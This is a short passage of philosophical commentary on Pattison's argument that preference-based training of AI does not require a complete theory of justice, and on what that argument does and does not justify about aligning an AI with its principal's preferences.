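Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, argues that training on preferences doesn't need a complete theory of justice, in response to critics who often say it lacks an ethical foundation. People can recognise that one response is better than another without knowing what the best possible response is. Developers can use those judgments to reduce known harms such as hate speech, then collect new judgments and revise the model again.

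Pattison adds that aiming at an ideal can mislead, because if we can't reach it, the best available option may not be the one that most resembles it. In a later version of the argument, Pattison maintains that lacking fixed principles and constantly revising, which critics treat as defects, are strengths when people disagree and circumstances are complicated.

Pattison's argument is a good reason to keep using comparisons, including for the role standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, since annotators can compare how well two responses meet a standard. It also allows for people changing, because developers can collect new judgments, although the AI may already have influenced those judgments. But a developer who expects to keep revising the target isn't claiming that any one set of preferences is the right one to match. So the argument can justify training on preferences without showing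 that an aligned AI must have its principal's utility function.
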